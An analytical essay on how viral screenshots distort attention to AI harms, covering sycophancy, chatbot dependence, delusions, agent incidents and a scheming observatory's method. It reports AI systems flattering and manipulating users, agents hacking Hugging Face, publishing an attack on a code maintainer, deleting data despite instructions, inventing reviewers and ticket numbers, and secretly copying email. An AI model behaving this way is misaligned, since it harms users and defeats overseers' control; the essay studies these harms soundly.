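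A deliberately more flattering version cancelled most of the benefit but did not leave people further apart than those who had no chatbot. Participants also enjoyed it less, which conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' findings on users' preferences. Perhaps people like flattery only in moderation. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

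The two sets of results can both be right, because an investment decision is very different from a quarrel with a friend. In a quarrel, the missing information is mostly the other person's side, which a flattering chatbot tends to leave out. So the worry is strongest for personal advice, which is a common use. According to The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*, a Russian summary of a late-2026 New York Times report, internal OpenAI documents put life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those concerned relationships. OpenAI also found that the advice could reinforce users' initial feelings instead of helping them step back.

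None of this reached the public through a screenshot, but the April posts made sycophancy widely known, which may have led more people to read later studies.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot has almost none of the properties that help posts about a harm go viral, so nearly everything known about how common it is comes from trials, surveys and company logs.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Participants reported how lonely they were, how much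 they socialised and how distressed they would feel without the chatbot.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led some of them to use the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly on average across all participants, but since everyone used a chatbot, we can't tell whether it caused the drop.

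Participants also spent little time with the chatbot, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial did not measure anything close to six hours of use a day.

Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. The assigned daily prompts covered topics such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. Anyone checking screenshots of these conversations for signs of unhealthy attachment would probably have passed over them.

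*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) similarly argues from the trial that people drift into relying on AI for emotional support through routine use, because each good experience makes the next one more likely. If that is right, there is no dramatic moment for anyone to report.

OpenAI's logs offer a view of far more people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated what share of users showed certain signs in a given week:

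| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 350,000 to 630,000 |
| **Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 750,000 to 1.35 million |
| **Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 750,000 to 1.35 million |

The last column multiplies OpenAI's shares by the company's weekly user counts for April 2025 (500 million) and February 2026 (900 million). The October 2025 number was probably between the two. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap.

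OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count, because even an accurate detector will flag many people by mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are too attached. A detector that finds 80 of them, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, will flag about 180 people. The company would report a share of 0.18% instead of the true 0.10%, and more than half the people it flagged would not be too attached. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't correct for this.

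A weekly share also gives little information about how people change. It would be the same whether a million people each had one bad week or a million had been dependent for a year, and only the second is a cumulative harm. OpenAI could follow the same users over time, but it did not do so for its October figures.

Researchers still disagree about what to call the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that a small group of users has developed, or risks developing, a pathological dependence on chatbots, but it describes the mental health evidence as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but they did not think the studies showed true psychological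 attachment or a distinct addiction.

### Many accounts read together

A single account of someone losing touch with reality after months of talking to a chatbot is easy to dismiss, since people also develop delusions without chatbots. In spring 2025, a Reddit thread about "ChatGPT induced psychosis" collected similar stories about people's partners and relatives, and *Rolling Stone* reported on it in early May. The stories included few striking chatbot replies, so one screenshot would not have drawn attention, but many strangers describing the same pattern did.

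Reporters then collected cases more carefully. By November 2025 the New York Times had identified nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected through a form on its website. Users wrote 95 of them, and people close to a user wrote the other 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those, the chatbot had supported the belief. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned isolation, and four described a suicide.

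Relatives and friends were about 38 percentage points more likely than users themselves to report that the user had lost insight, meaning the ability to recognise that something was wrong. This may be because relatives write in about the worst cases. But it is hard for someone in the middle of a delusion to notice it, so this harm may not become public unless someone else does.

Most of the harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025. That timing fits the theory that GPT-4o's flattery played a part, but the number of users was also growing, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats that April. The reporting form opened in August, and people may be more likely to report something recent. The two clinicians who read each account agreed on whether it described delusions only 71% of the time. Morrin and colleagues make no claim about cause or prevalence, and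 treat the reports as an early signal that calls for proper monitoring.

Screenshots can also reveal more in bulk than one at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, gathered 35,390 excerpts and posts from a Reddit forum about Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or partner. In one, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said they should, to spend more time with it. On its own this reads as a joke, but Zhang and colleagues found 639 cases of Replika trying to control or dominate users, and 1,358 in which it brushed aside their feelings.

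They classed 29% of the collected screenshots as harmful, but that is a share of what users chose to post. Pooling the screenshots was useful mainly because it helped to identify kinds of harm that earlier lists had missed.

Forums show sudden changes better than gradual ones, because the same sort of people are posting before and after. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor, and the share of negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts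 expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health.

Reddit users are not typical, and the researchers measured words without assessing anyone clinically. Even so, the result points to a downside of making the chatbot less flattering. Mockery of the April update made that change look like an obvious improvement, and for most people it may have been one. But it hurt people who had grown attached to the old model, and few of them had been posting the jokes.

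### Harms with no output to capture

Some harms caused by AI occur without the AI producing a bad output. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without this help after they had got used to it.

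A study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software for detecting polyps covered only the 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the people in whom they would previously have found one.

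The examinations were not assigned at random, so the patients may have differed and the doctors' workload may have changed. One study of experienced doctors at four centres also can't settle whether AI erodes skill in general. But it is hard to see how a patient or a doctor could have reported the problem. The AI was switched off during these examinations, the patient saw a normal result, and the doctor could not know what they had overlooked. Only a comparison of rates over time could show the fall, and that comparison was possible because the centres had records from before the software arrived.

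Dialect prejudice is similar, although here the model does produce an output. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024) gave language models pairs of texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. The texts never mentioned race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented trial where the speaker's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of Standard American English speakers.

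Nobody could see a difference of under seven points by looking at one verdict. A defendant would see only their own conviction, much as a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection. Hofmann and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4, which developers have since replaced, and the trial was an artificial test rather than a real use of the technology.

Their most relevant finding is about training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more polite. Models with this training described Black people more positively when asked about them directly, but their prejudice about dialect remained. The training reduces the kind of reply that would cause outrage in a screenshot, so a developer who judged progress by the absence of scandals would have thought the models were getting fairer.

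### Incidents involving agents

Sudden, serious failures can also go unseen if no ordinary user is present. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The public heard about the attack from Hugging Face, and several days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The evidence was in the two companies' systems, so the public could not have posted it.

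A wider collection has the same pattern. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and took 24 from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Companies shared the other two anonymously. None came from a viral post, but METR did not search social media, so the list can't show that users never catch such behaviour.

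The list depends heavily on which companies choose to report incidents. Of the 24 published cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which is better evidence that Anthropic is open than that its models behave unusually badly. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

### Whether the research came before the scandal

Developers could fairly say that they study quiet harms without waiting for a public embarrassment. Researchers at Anthropic published a study of sycophancy in 2023, well before the GPT-4o update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI began studying emotional attachment after it developed a humanlike voice for ChatGPT in 2024 and noticed outside testers telling the chatbot "I'll miss you". No scandal prompted the survey of more than 4,000 users or the trial with MIT that followed.

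After the trial linked heavy use to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to three employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

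| Date | What OpenAI's staff had learned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | The trial linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence; executives received strange emails from users | Published the trial; did not adopt break reminders |
| **April 2025** | Some testers thought the new GPT-4o felt "slightly off" | Released it, then withdrew it after complaints |
| **May 2025** | Its release checks had no test for sycophancy | Began adding one |
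| **October 2025** | Its estimates of how many users showed signs of distress or attachment | Added emotional reliance and further mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests |
| **May 2026** | Warning signs can be spread across separate conversations | Gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs, for self-harm and harm to others |

The colleagues who doubted the trial were right that it can't prove heavy use does damage. But a break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to reverse, so it needed less proof than a major redesign would. OpenAI had released the flattering update based on a small A/B test a few weeks after publishing the trial, which suggests that it asked for less evidence when the evidence favored a product that users liked.

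OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure relies on the company's own definition of a good reply. Mental health experts who compared answers to difficult examples found a 42% improvement over GPT-4o. The two measurements used different conversations and different starting points, so the gap between them isn't evidence that OpenAI exaggerated.

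OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier conversation. Since a change in May 2026, the company's software writes brief notes on serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use later. In OpenAI's tests with its current default model, safe replies in the suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. Users can't detect slow harms this way for one another, because nobody else sees all of a person's conversations.

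The notes cover only acute dangers, so someone who is gradually replacing friends with a chatbot but never mentions self-harm doesn't get one. By then OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over mental health, which a court had grouped into a single proceeding in California. It is unknown whether the lawsuits influenced the choice to cover only acute dangers, and suicide would be a sensible place to start even without them.

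## How can viral posts be used as evidence without setting the agenda?

Several slow harms became visible only when somebody collected many cases and read them together, as clinicians did with 185 accounts of people who had got into trouble with chatbots. Researchers can do the same with posts about AI failures. They can search for every post of a certain kind and count each one equally, however many views it has, instead of reacting to whichever screenshot spreads.

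### Collecting posts on purpose

The Loss of Control Observatory does this for AI systems that act against the wishes of the people using them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method and reports findings from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

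They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the developer or user intends. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only at odds with those intentions. In one case, an AI agent openly deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop.

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a saved conversation, and contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear. They found more than three million posts, so they used language models to sort them.

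| Stage | What remained | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search on X** | Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 | – |
| **Screening by a cheap model** | Posts that might describe scheming | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| **Scoring by a stronger model** | Reports that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| **Removing duplicates** | Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The researchers told the cheap model to keep any post that might be relevant, since the next stage could discard the mistakes. They told the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A post scored 5 if a screenshot or transcript clearly showed the behaviour and an ordinary explanation was less plausible, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. Jokes scored 0 and complaints about political bias scored 1, so the observatory would have ignored most of the posts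 about Gemini's pictures in 2024.

To remove duplicates, software grouped reports with similar wording, then merged groups about the same product and the same kind of action if they appeared within 60 days of each other and their texts were similar enough. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand so that each counted once, however many people had posted about it. This removes most of the advantage that a famous failure has in a raw count of posts. But it can also undercount, because two people who lost files to the same agent in the same month might be counted as one incident.

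Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The experts reached 0.70 with each other. Nine language models then scored the same posts, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than either expert, because the consensus was usually the average of their scores, and an average is steadier than one person's scores.

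Several of the incidents involve Claude, so Claude Opus 4.6 was also judging its own maker's products. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as another rater did not improve agreement with the experts, which is mildly reassuring.

I worry more that only about 1 in 200 of the posts that passed screening scored the 5 or more needed to be kept. If the model had wrongly given that score to just one in 400 worthless posts, about 450 of the 895 reports would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts can't detect an error that rare. The total also depends heavily on the minimum score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182.

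The strongest evidence came from a case documented by much more than a screenshot. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool for the Python programming language, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner shared its system prompt, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this. This was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9.

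### What a rising count shows

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. If people had only been complaining more about AI, the three counts should have risen by similar factors, so more complaining is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

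But the comparison counts measure how much people talked about AI, not how much they used AI agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released models more capable of agent work during the five months, and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in November. If, to use invented numbers, people used agents three times as much and each user became 1.6 times as likely to post a clear transcript of a failure, the count of reported failures would be 4.8 times as high, even though the agents behaved no worse per session. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method can't separate these causes and that they would need the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, which the AI companies have.

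The search terms also limit what the observatory can find. It treats a post with a few views the same as a viral one, but one of the two ways a post could qualify was by expressing shock, surprise or fear. A screenshot posted with the calm comment "it skipped the last file again" might never be collected. Emotion therefore still affects what researchers see, though less than it does in a feed.

Most of the incidents recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Developers know what a program should have done, often have a full record of what it did, and use X to discuss their tools. A clerk using an employer's AI system for benefit claims may have none of these advantages. Employers' confidentiality rules also prevent some developers from posting.

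Researchers running experiments have found unfaithful reasoning, in which the reasoning a model writes out differs from what actually produced its answer. The observatory found no clear cases of it, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that it may be too subtle for users to notice. They also found no sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), because they define it as something that happens in tests. In both cases, the lack of findings mostly reflects what users could have seen.

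The method can sometimes catch a deception that unfolds slowly. Over several months, Grok gave a user made-up ticket numbers and waiting times for edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, and described a team of human reviewers that did not exist. No single reply would have looked wrong. The incident is in the collection because the user eventually challenged Grok and posted the result.

In several of the published incidents, part of the evidence is that the AI "admitted" what it had done. In one, a user pressed an agent about a computer system design it had recommended, and the agent conceded that it had a "control bias" towards keeping itself at the centre. This is weak evidence for the same reason that Gemini's denials about the KFC screenshots were. A chatbot can confess because the user seems to expect it to.

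The most damaging incidents are also the hardest to classify. Claude Code, a programming agent, deleted a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions. A user asked Google's Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased a whole drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that misunderstood instructions may explain such cases better than scheming does. The loss is the same either way, but anyone deciding what to fix needs to know the cause.

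The July 2026 figures show how easily a count like this can mislead when it becomes news. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents that month, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. But Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a daily rate of 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also became public in mid-July. People may have watched their own agents more closely afterwards and posted more of what they saw, though nobody has tested this.

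Eastern Eye reports that most of the incidents caused no significant harm, though the observatory rated a growing share of them as more severe. In one, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. The person removed presumably didn't know why, so only the user could have reported it.

The OECD's automated monitor then filed the news story about the July total as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, with an AI-generated explanation that the harms included "injury to persons via cyberattacks". The entry makes more than 300 mostly minor incidents look like one serious incident, and anyone adding up the monitor's entries would count the news story as an incident.

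The incidents the observatory collected show that some behaviour previously seen only in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. The rise in their number is a good reason for companies to search their own records of agent sessions, but it is weak evidence that agents have become five times as likely to misbehave.

### What medicine and food safety learned

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, because some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Regulators collect reports and look for drugs and symptoms that occur together more often than chance would predict. Many patients also describe side effects on social media, and WEB-RADR, a European partnership between public bodies and drug companies, tested whether the same statistics would work on those posts.

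The project tested whether statistical analysis of social media posts would have detected known drug problems. It used two reference sets, one of 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels and one of 200 safety signals that had already been validated. The researchers gathered Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015, about 2.0 million for the FDA set and 4.3 million for the other. They advised against using general social media for broad statistical signal detection, but saw a possible use in narrow areas, such as the effects of taking a drug during pregnancy and the misuse of medicines.

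*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, disputes how much weight the WEB-RADR advice deserves. WEB-RADR mostly found side effects by matching strings of text, a method the reviewers call extremely basic even for its time. Such software could easily miss a patient who wrote "my legs are killing me" instead of "muscle pain". The observatory's language models would recognize the symptom, so this objection to WEB-RADR doesn't apply to the observatory.

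Better software can't fix the other weakness, which is that the people who post aren't representative. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared 998 posts about atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, on the website AskaPatient with 69,003 reports about it to the FDA. The people posting were about ten years younger on average than the patients in the FDA reports (53.9 against 64.0). Only 2.5% of the pain they described was serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA reports, so the posts alone would have made the drug seem much milder. Patients with a serious reaction usually see a doctor, who may file a report, but there is no obvious equivalent for someone who comes to depend on a chatbot.

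Monitoring posts has worked better for food poisoning. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* describes a pilot project in which New York City epidemiologists reviewed 468 recent or possibly recent complaints of illness on the review site Yelp and identified three unreported restaurant outbreaks. Only 15 of the 468 people had also called 311, the city's complaint line. The health department messaged 290 other reviewers about the line, and of the 32 who replied, 25 said they hadn't known about it or would keep it in mind.

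Reading the 468 complaints took little effort and revealed three outbreaks that the city would otherwise have missed. Chicago's health department tried something similar with Twitter, launching a website called FoodBorne Chicago in March 2013. *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris, Mansour and colleagues, 2014) reports that project staff answered 270 tweets in the first ten months. *Evaluating the Implementation of a Twitter-Based Foodborne Illness Reporting Tool*, a study from St. Louis, notes that inspections prompted by consumers find more serious violations than routine ones. That finding covers complaints in general, but it suggests that customers are fairly good at identifying which restaurants to inspect.

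These projects had a much narrower task than WEB-RADR. A complaint about food poisoning usually names the restaurant, and people who ate the same meal fell ill from the same cause, so a handful of posts can be enough. Health officials could also contact the poster through Yelp and then inspect the kitchen.

Posts about AI could be used in the same way to investigate, for example, which coding agents delete files after a user has told them not to. A researcher could ask the person who posted for the full transcript, but outsiders can't inspect the company's logs as an inspector can inspect a kitchen.

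### Handling one viral report

A company will sometimes have to decide what to do about a viral post before anyone has collected any data. I propose the six steps below, which draw on the observatory's checks and on what went wrong with Sydney, Gemini and Grok. I know of no company or regulator that has tested the whole sequence.

1. Preserve the post, its replies and any share link, with the time and the version of the system.
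2. Authenticate it.
3. Repeat the prompt many times and count the failures.
4. Search the logs for the whole class of failure.
5. Rate the severity without seeing how many people viewed the post.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

If a serious harm is still going on, the company should stop it before investigating further. In July 2025, for example, Grok needed to be switched off on X before any log search.

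Posts need to be saved quickly because they can disappear. Jianghan's vanished from RedNote within days, and xAI deleted many of Grok's antisemitic replies. A company that has to remove harmful content can still keep a private copy and record its time and context. Sexual images of children are an exception, since even holding copies may be illegal.

Authentication has to cover more than fake screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list three other ways a report can mislead: the user may have exaggerated, the behaviour may have been an ordinary error, or the transcript may come from an experiment. Their scoring marks down such reports but doesn't eliminate them, and they suggest contacting the author when more certainty matters. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report their own reactions to medicines. Those reports are useful collectively,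 even though officials can't guarantee each one. A company can check a single post more reliably because it can look up the conversation.

Repeating the prompt gives the post something it never had, which is a denominator. As with the insults in the earlier example, about 300 clean tries put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. That figure comes from the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the fault has probability p on each try. Setting this to 5% for 300 tries gives

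p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

When no tries fail, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives the approximate limit. One failure in the 300 tries would raise it to about 1.6%.

Even a failure rate just under 1% means nearly 500 failures a day if 50,000 people a day send a similar request. The tries also have to be independent, and a tester can easily break this rule without noticing. For example, if someone writes the request in ten ways and runs each version 30 times, but the fault depends entirely on the wording, each version will either always fail or never fail. The test then contains only ten independent tries, and ten clean results leave open the possibility that 26% of wordings fail.

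When one embarrassing output goes viral, searching the logs is a way to measure how common similar outputs are. The search should cover the kind of harm, not just the words in the post. After the Yuanbao incident, for example, looking for the word "stupid" would have missed most insults. Suppose software searches ten million conversations for hostility and flags 5,000. If staff read 200 of those and judge 60 to be hostile, about 1,500 of the flagged conversations probably are.

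They also need to read some of the conversations the software did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find no hostility, the shortcut gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the rate among unflagged conversations. But 0.1% of ten million is 10,000, so the search may still have missed more cases than it found. A company that reports only the 1,500 cases it found is giving the lower end of a wide range.

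Hiding the view count from reviewers matters because a number like 15 million is hard to forget. The screenshots in which Gemini seemed to threaten a man asking about KFC were viewed nearly that many times, whereas a false claim of drug use in Rebecca Green's medical record had no screenshot to spread. Someone reading plain descriptions of the two would probably rate Green's case as worse. The observatory removed usernames for privacy before anyone reviewed a post, which also hides whether the author is famous. Staff at the company may already have seen the viral post, though, so it would help to mix it with ordinary complaints and have another team review them all.

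The company can consider the view count when it decides how fast to act. Publicity drew abusive users to Grok in July 2025, so a widely seen fault can become more harmful within hours. The company should act faster because of that risk, not because the coverage is embarrassing.

The record should include decisions to do nothing. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a standard format for recording failures by AI agents, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the failure and what effects followed. It also calls for recording near misses. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so no user could have noticed anything.

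Written records would also let someone compare how long a company takes to fix faults that went viral and faults nobody posted about, and check whether it asks for more evidence before adding a safeguard than before releasing something users like.

### Protecting work on quiet harms

Even when a company handles viral posts carefully, the people who post them still choose the subjects, so it also needs some work that goes ahead whatever is in the news. AI Incident Database (2025) contrasts Grok's praise of Hitler, which brought sustained coverage and a rapid response, with misleading clips that circulate in places with conflict and little international press. Its editors judge that the clips have a substantial cumulative effect.

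The simplest way to keep viral posts from setting the agenda is to reserve a share of staff time in advance for harms that don't go viral. The ten-person safety team from the earlier example works 2,200 days a year and uses 40 of them on each viral failure. If it reserves 30% of its time, or 660 days, then twelve viral failures in a bad year would take 480 days from the other 1,540 and none from the reserve. I found no published test of such a rule at an AI company. Managers could get around it by relabelling work or declaring an emergency every month, so it would do little unless someone outside the team could see the timesheets.

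Regular random sampling has a better record. OpenAI has estimated how often signs of attachment and distress appear in its conversations, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled Grok's images from outside the company. Sample size matters a great deal. A company that reads 3,000 random conversations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a harm that occurs in one of every 1,000.

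Measuring change takes a much larger sample. OpenAI found possible heightened attachment in 0.15% of its weekly users. A sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 such users. If a repair halved the problem, the next sample would contain seven or eight, but a drop that small could easily be chance. With 100,000 users, the fall from 150 to 75 would be too large to put down to chance. People can't read that many histories, so the company would have to rely on software whose errors it had measured.

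Sampling single conversations still misses harms that build up across many. Detecting those harms requires following the same people over time, as the MIT trial did for four weeks, or comparing records from before and after a change, as the Polish colonoscopy study did. Neither study shows what happens after a year of heavy chatbot use, and the model may no longer be in use by the time a year-long trial ends. A hospital or school should start measuring before it introduces AI so that, like the Polish centres, it has earlier records for comparison.

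Outside audits can look for harms that the company would rather not find. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, argue that competition corrects only excessive refusals, which drive customers to rivals. A company rarely loses the users its chatbot harms, and when a user is harmed, "often no one else learns of it at all". They overlook how much trouble a viral failure can cause, but their argument seems right to me for harms that stay private, and the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot support it.

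Testers tried to obtain six kinds of harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI over several messages, in English and French. For all but Meta AI, they tested both the consumer app and the version that developers use. Of 420 attempts, 145 (35%) fully succeeded. Attempts succeeded 67% of the time with Gemini's app, 5% with Meta's app and 2% with the developer version of Claude.

Such gaps between products are hard to learn about from viral posts, which seldom compare four chatbots' responses to the same request. But the audit measured how well products withstand someone determined to break them, not how often ordinary users come to harm. It also can't show whether extra safeguards explain why ChatGPT's app failed less often than the developer version (38% against 62%), because the app was mostly running a different model.

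The audit also looked for harmful text, which a user could have captured. It could not have found a person slowly withdrawing from friends while a chatbot said nothing objectionable. To find that, auditors would need long chat histories from consenting users. *Gender Shades* is still the best evidence that outside audits change products, because the companies it named improved their face analysis programs. But it studied a harm that auditors could measure quickly with a fixed set of photographs.

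### What the law asks companies to monitor

Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. They think these deadlines are too slow for an emergency, when officials may need information within hours or even minutes. The Act takes effect in stages, so the requirement does not yet bind every company it will eventually cover.

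Deadlines can miss quiet harms, because a deadline needs an event to start it and there may be no day on which anything serious happened. If a chatbot's flattery makes a million people slightly less willing to apologise, no single conversation is a serious incident, so a company could meet every deadline without ever looking for the harm.

The newest US federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it on 16 October 2026. According to Eurasia Review, it defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when no operator or attacker told it to. The guidance is mainly for companies training and testing advanced agents, so it does little for users of everyday chatbots. Listed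 companies must also tell investors about important risks, but filings under that rule have mostly left out harms to society.

Government testing can fill part of the gap for agents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Unlike the observatory, the institute knows how many runs went well. But it had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 isn't the failure rate of products on sale.

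Eastern Eye reports that the observatory's researchers want governments to make companies monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents. The researchers also want governments to have emergency powers to restrict an AI service temporarily. Canada may go further on chatbots. Bill C-34, which its government introduced on 10 June 2026, would place safety duties on consumer chatbots and set up a Digital Safety Commission. Steel and colleagues favour the bill because it would set minimum standards and make companies demonstrate that they meet them. Under such a duty, a regulator could ask for evidence about a harm before anyone had posted a screenshot of it.
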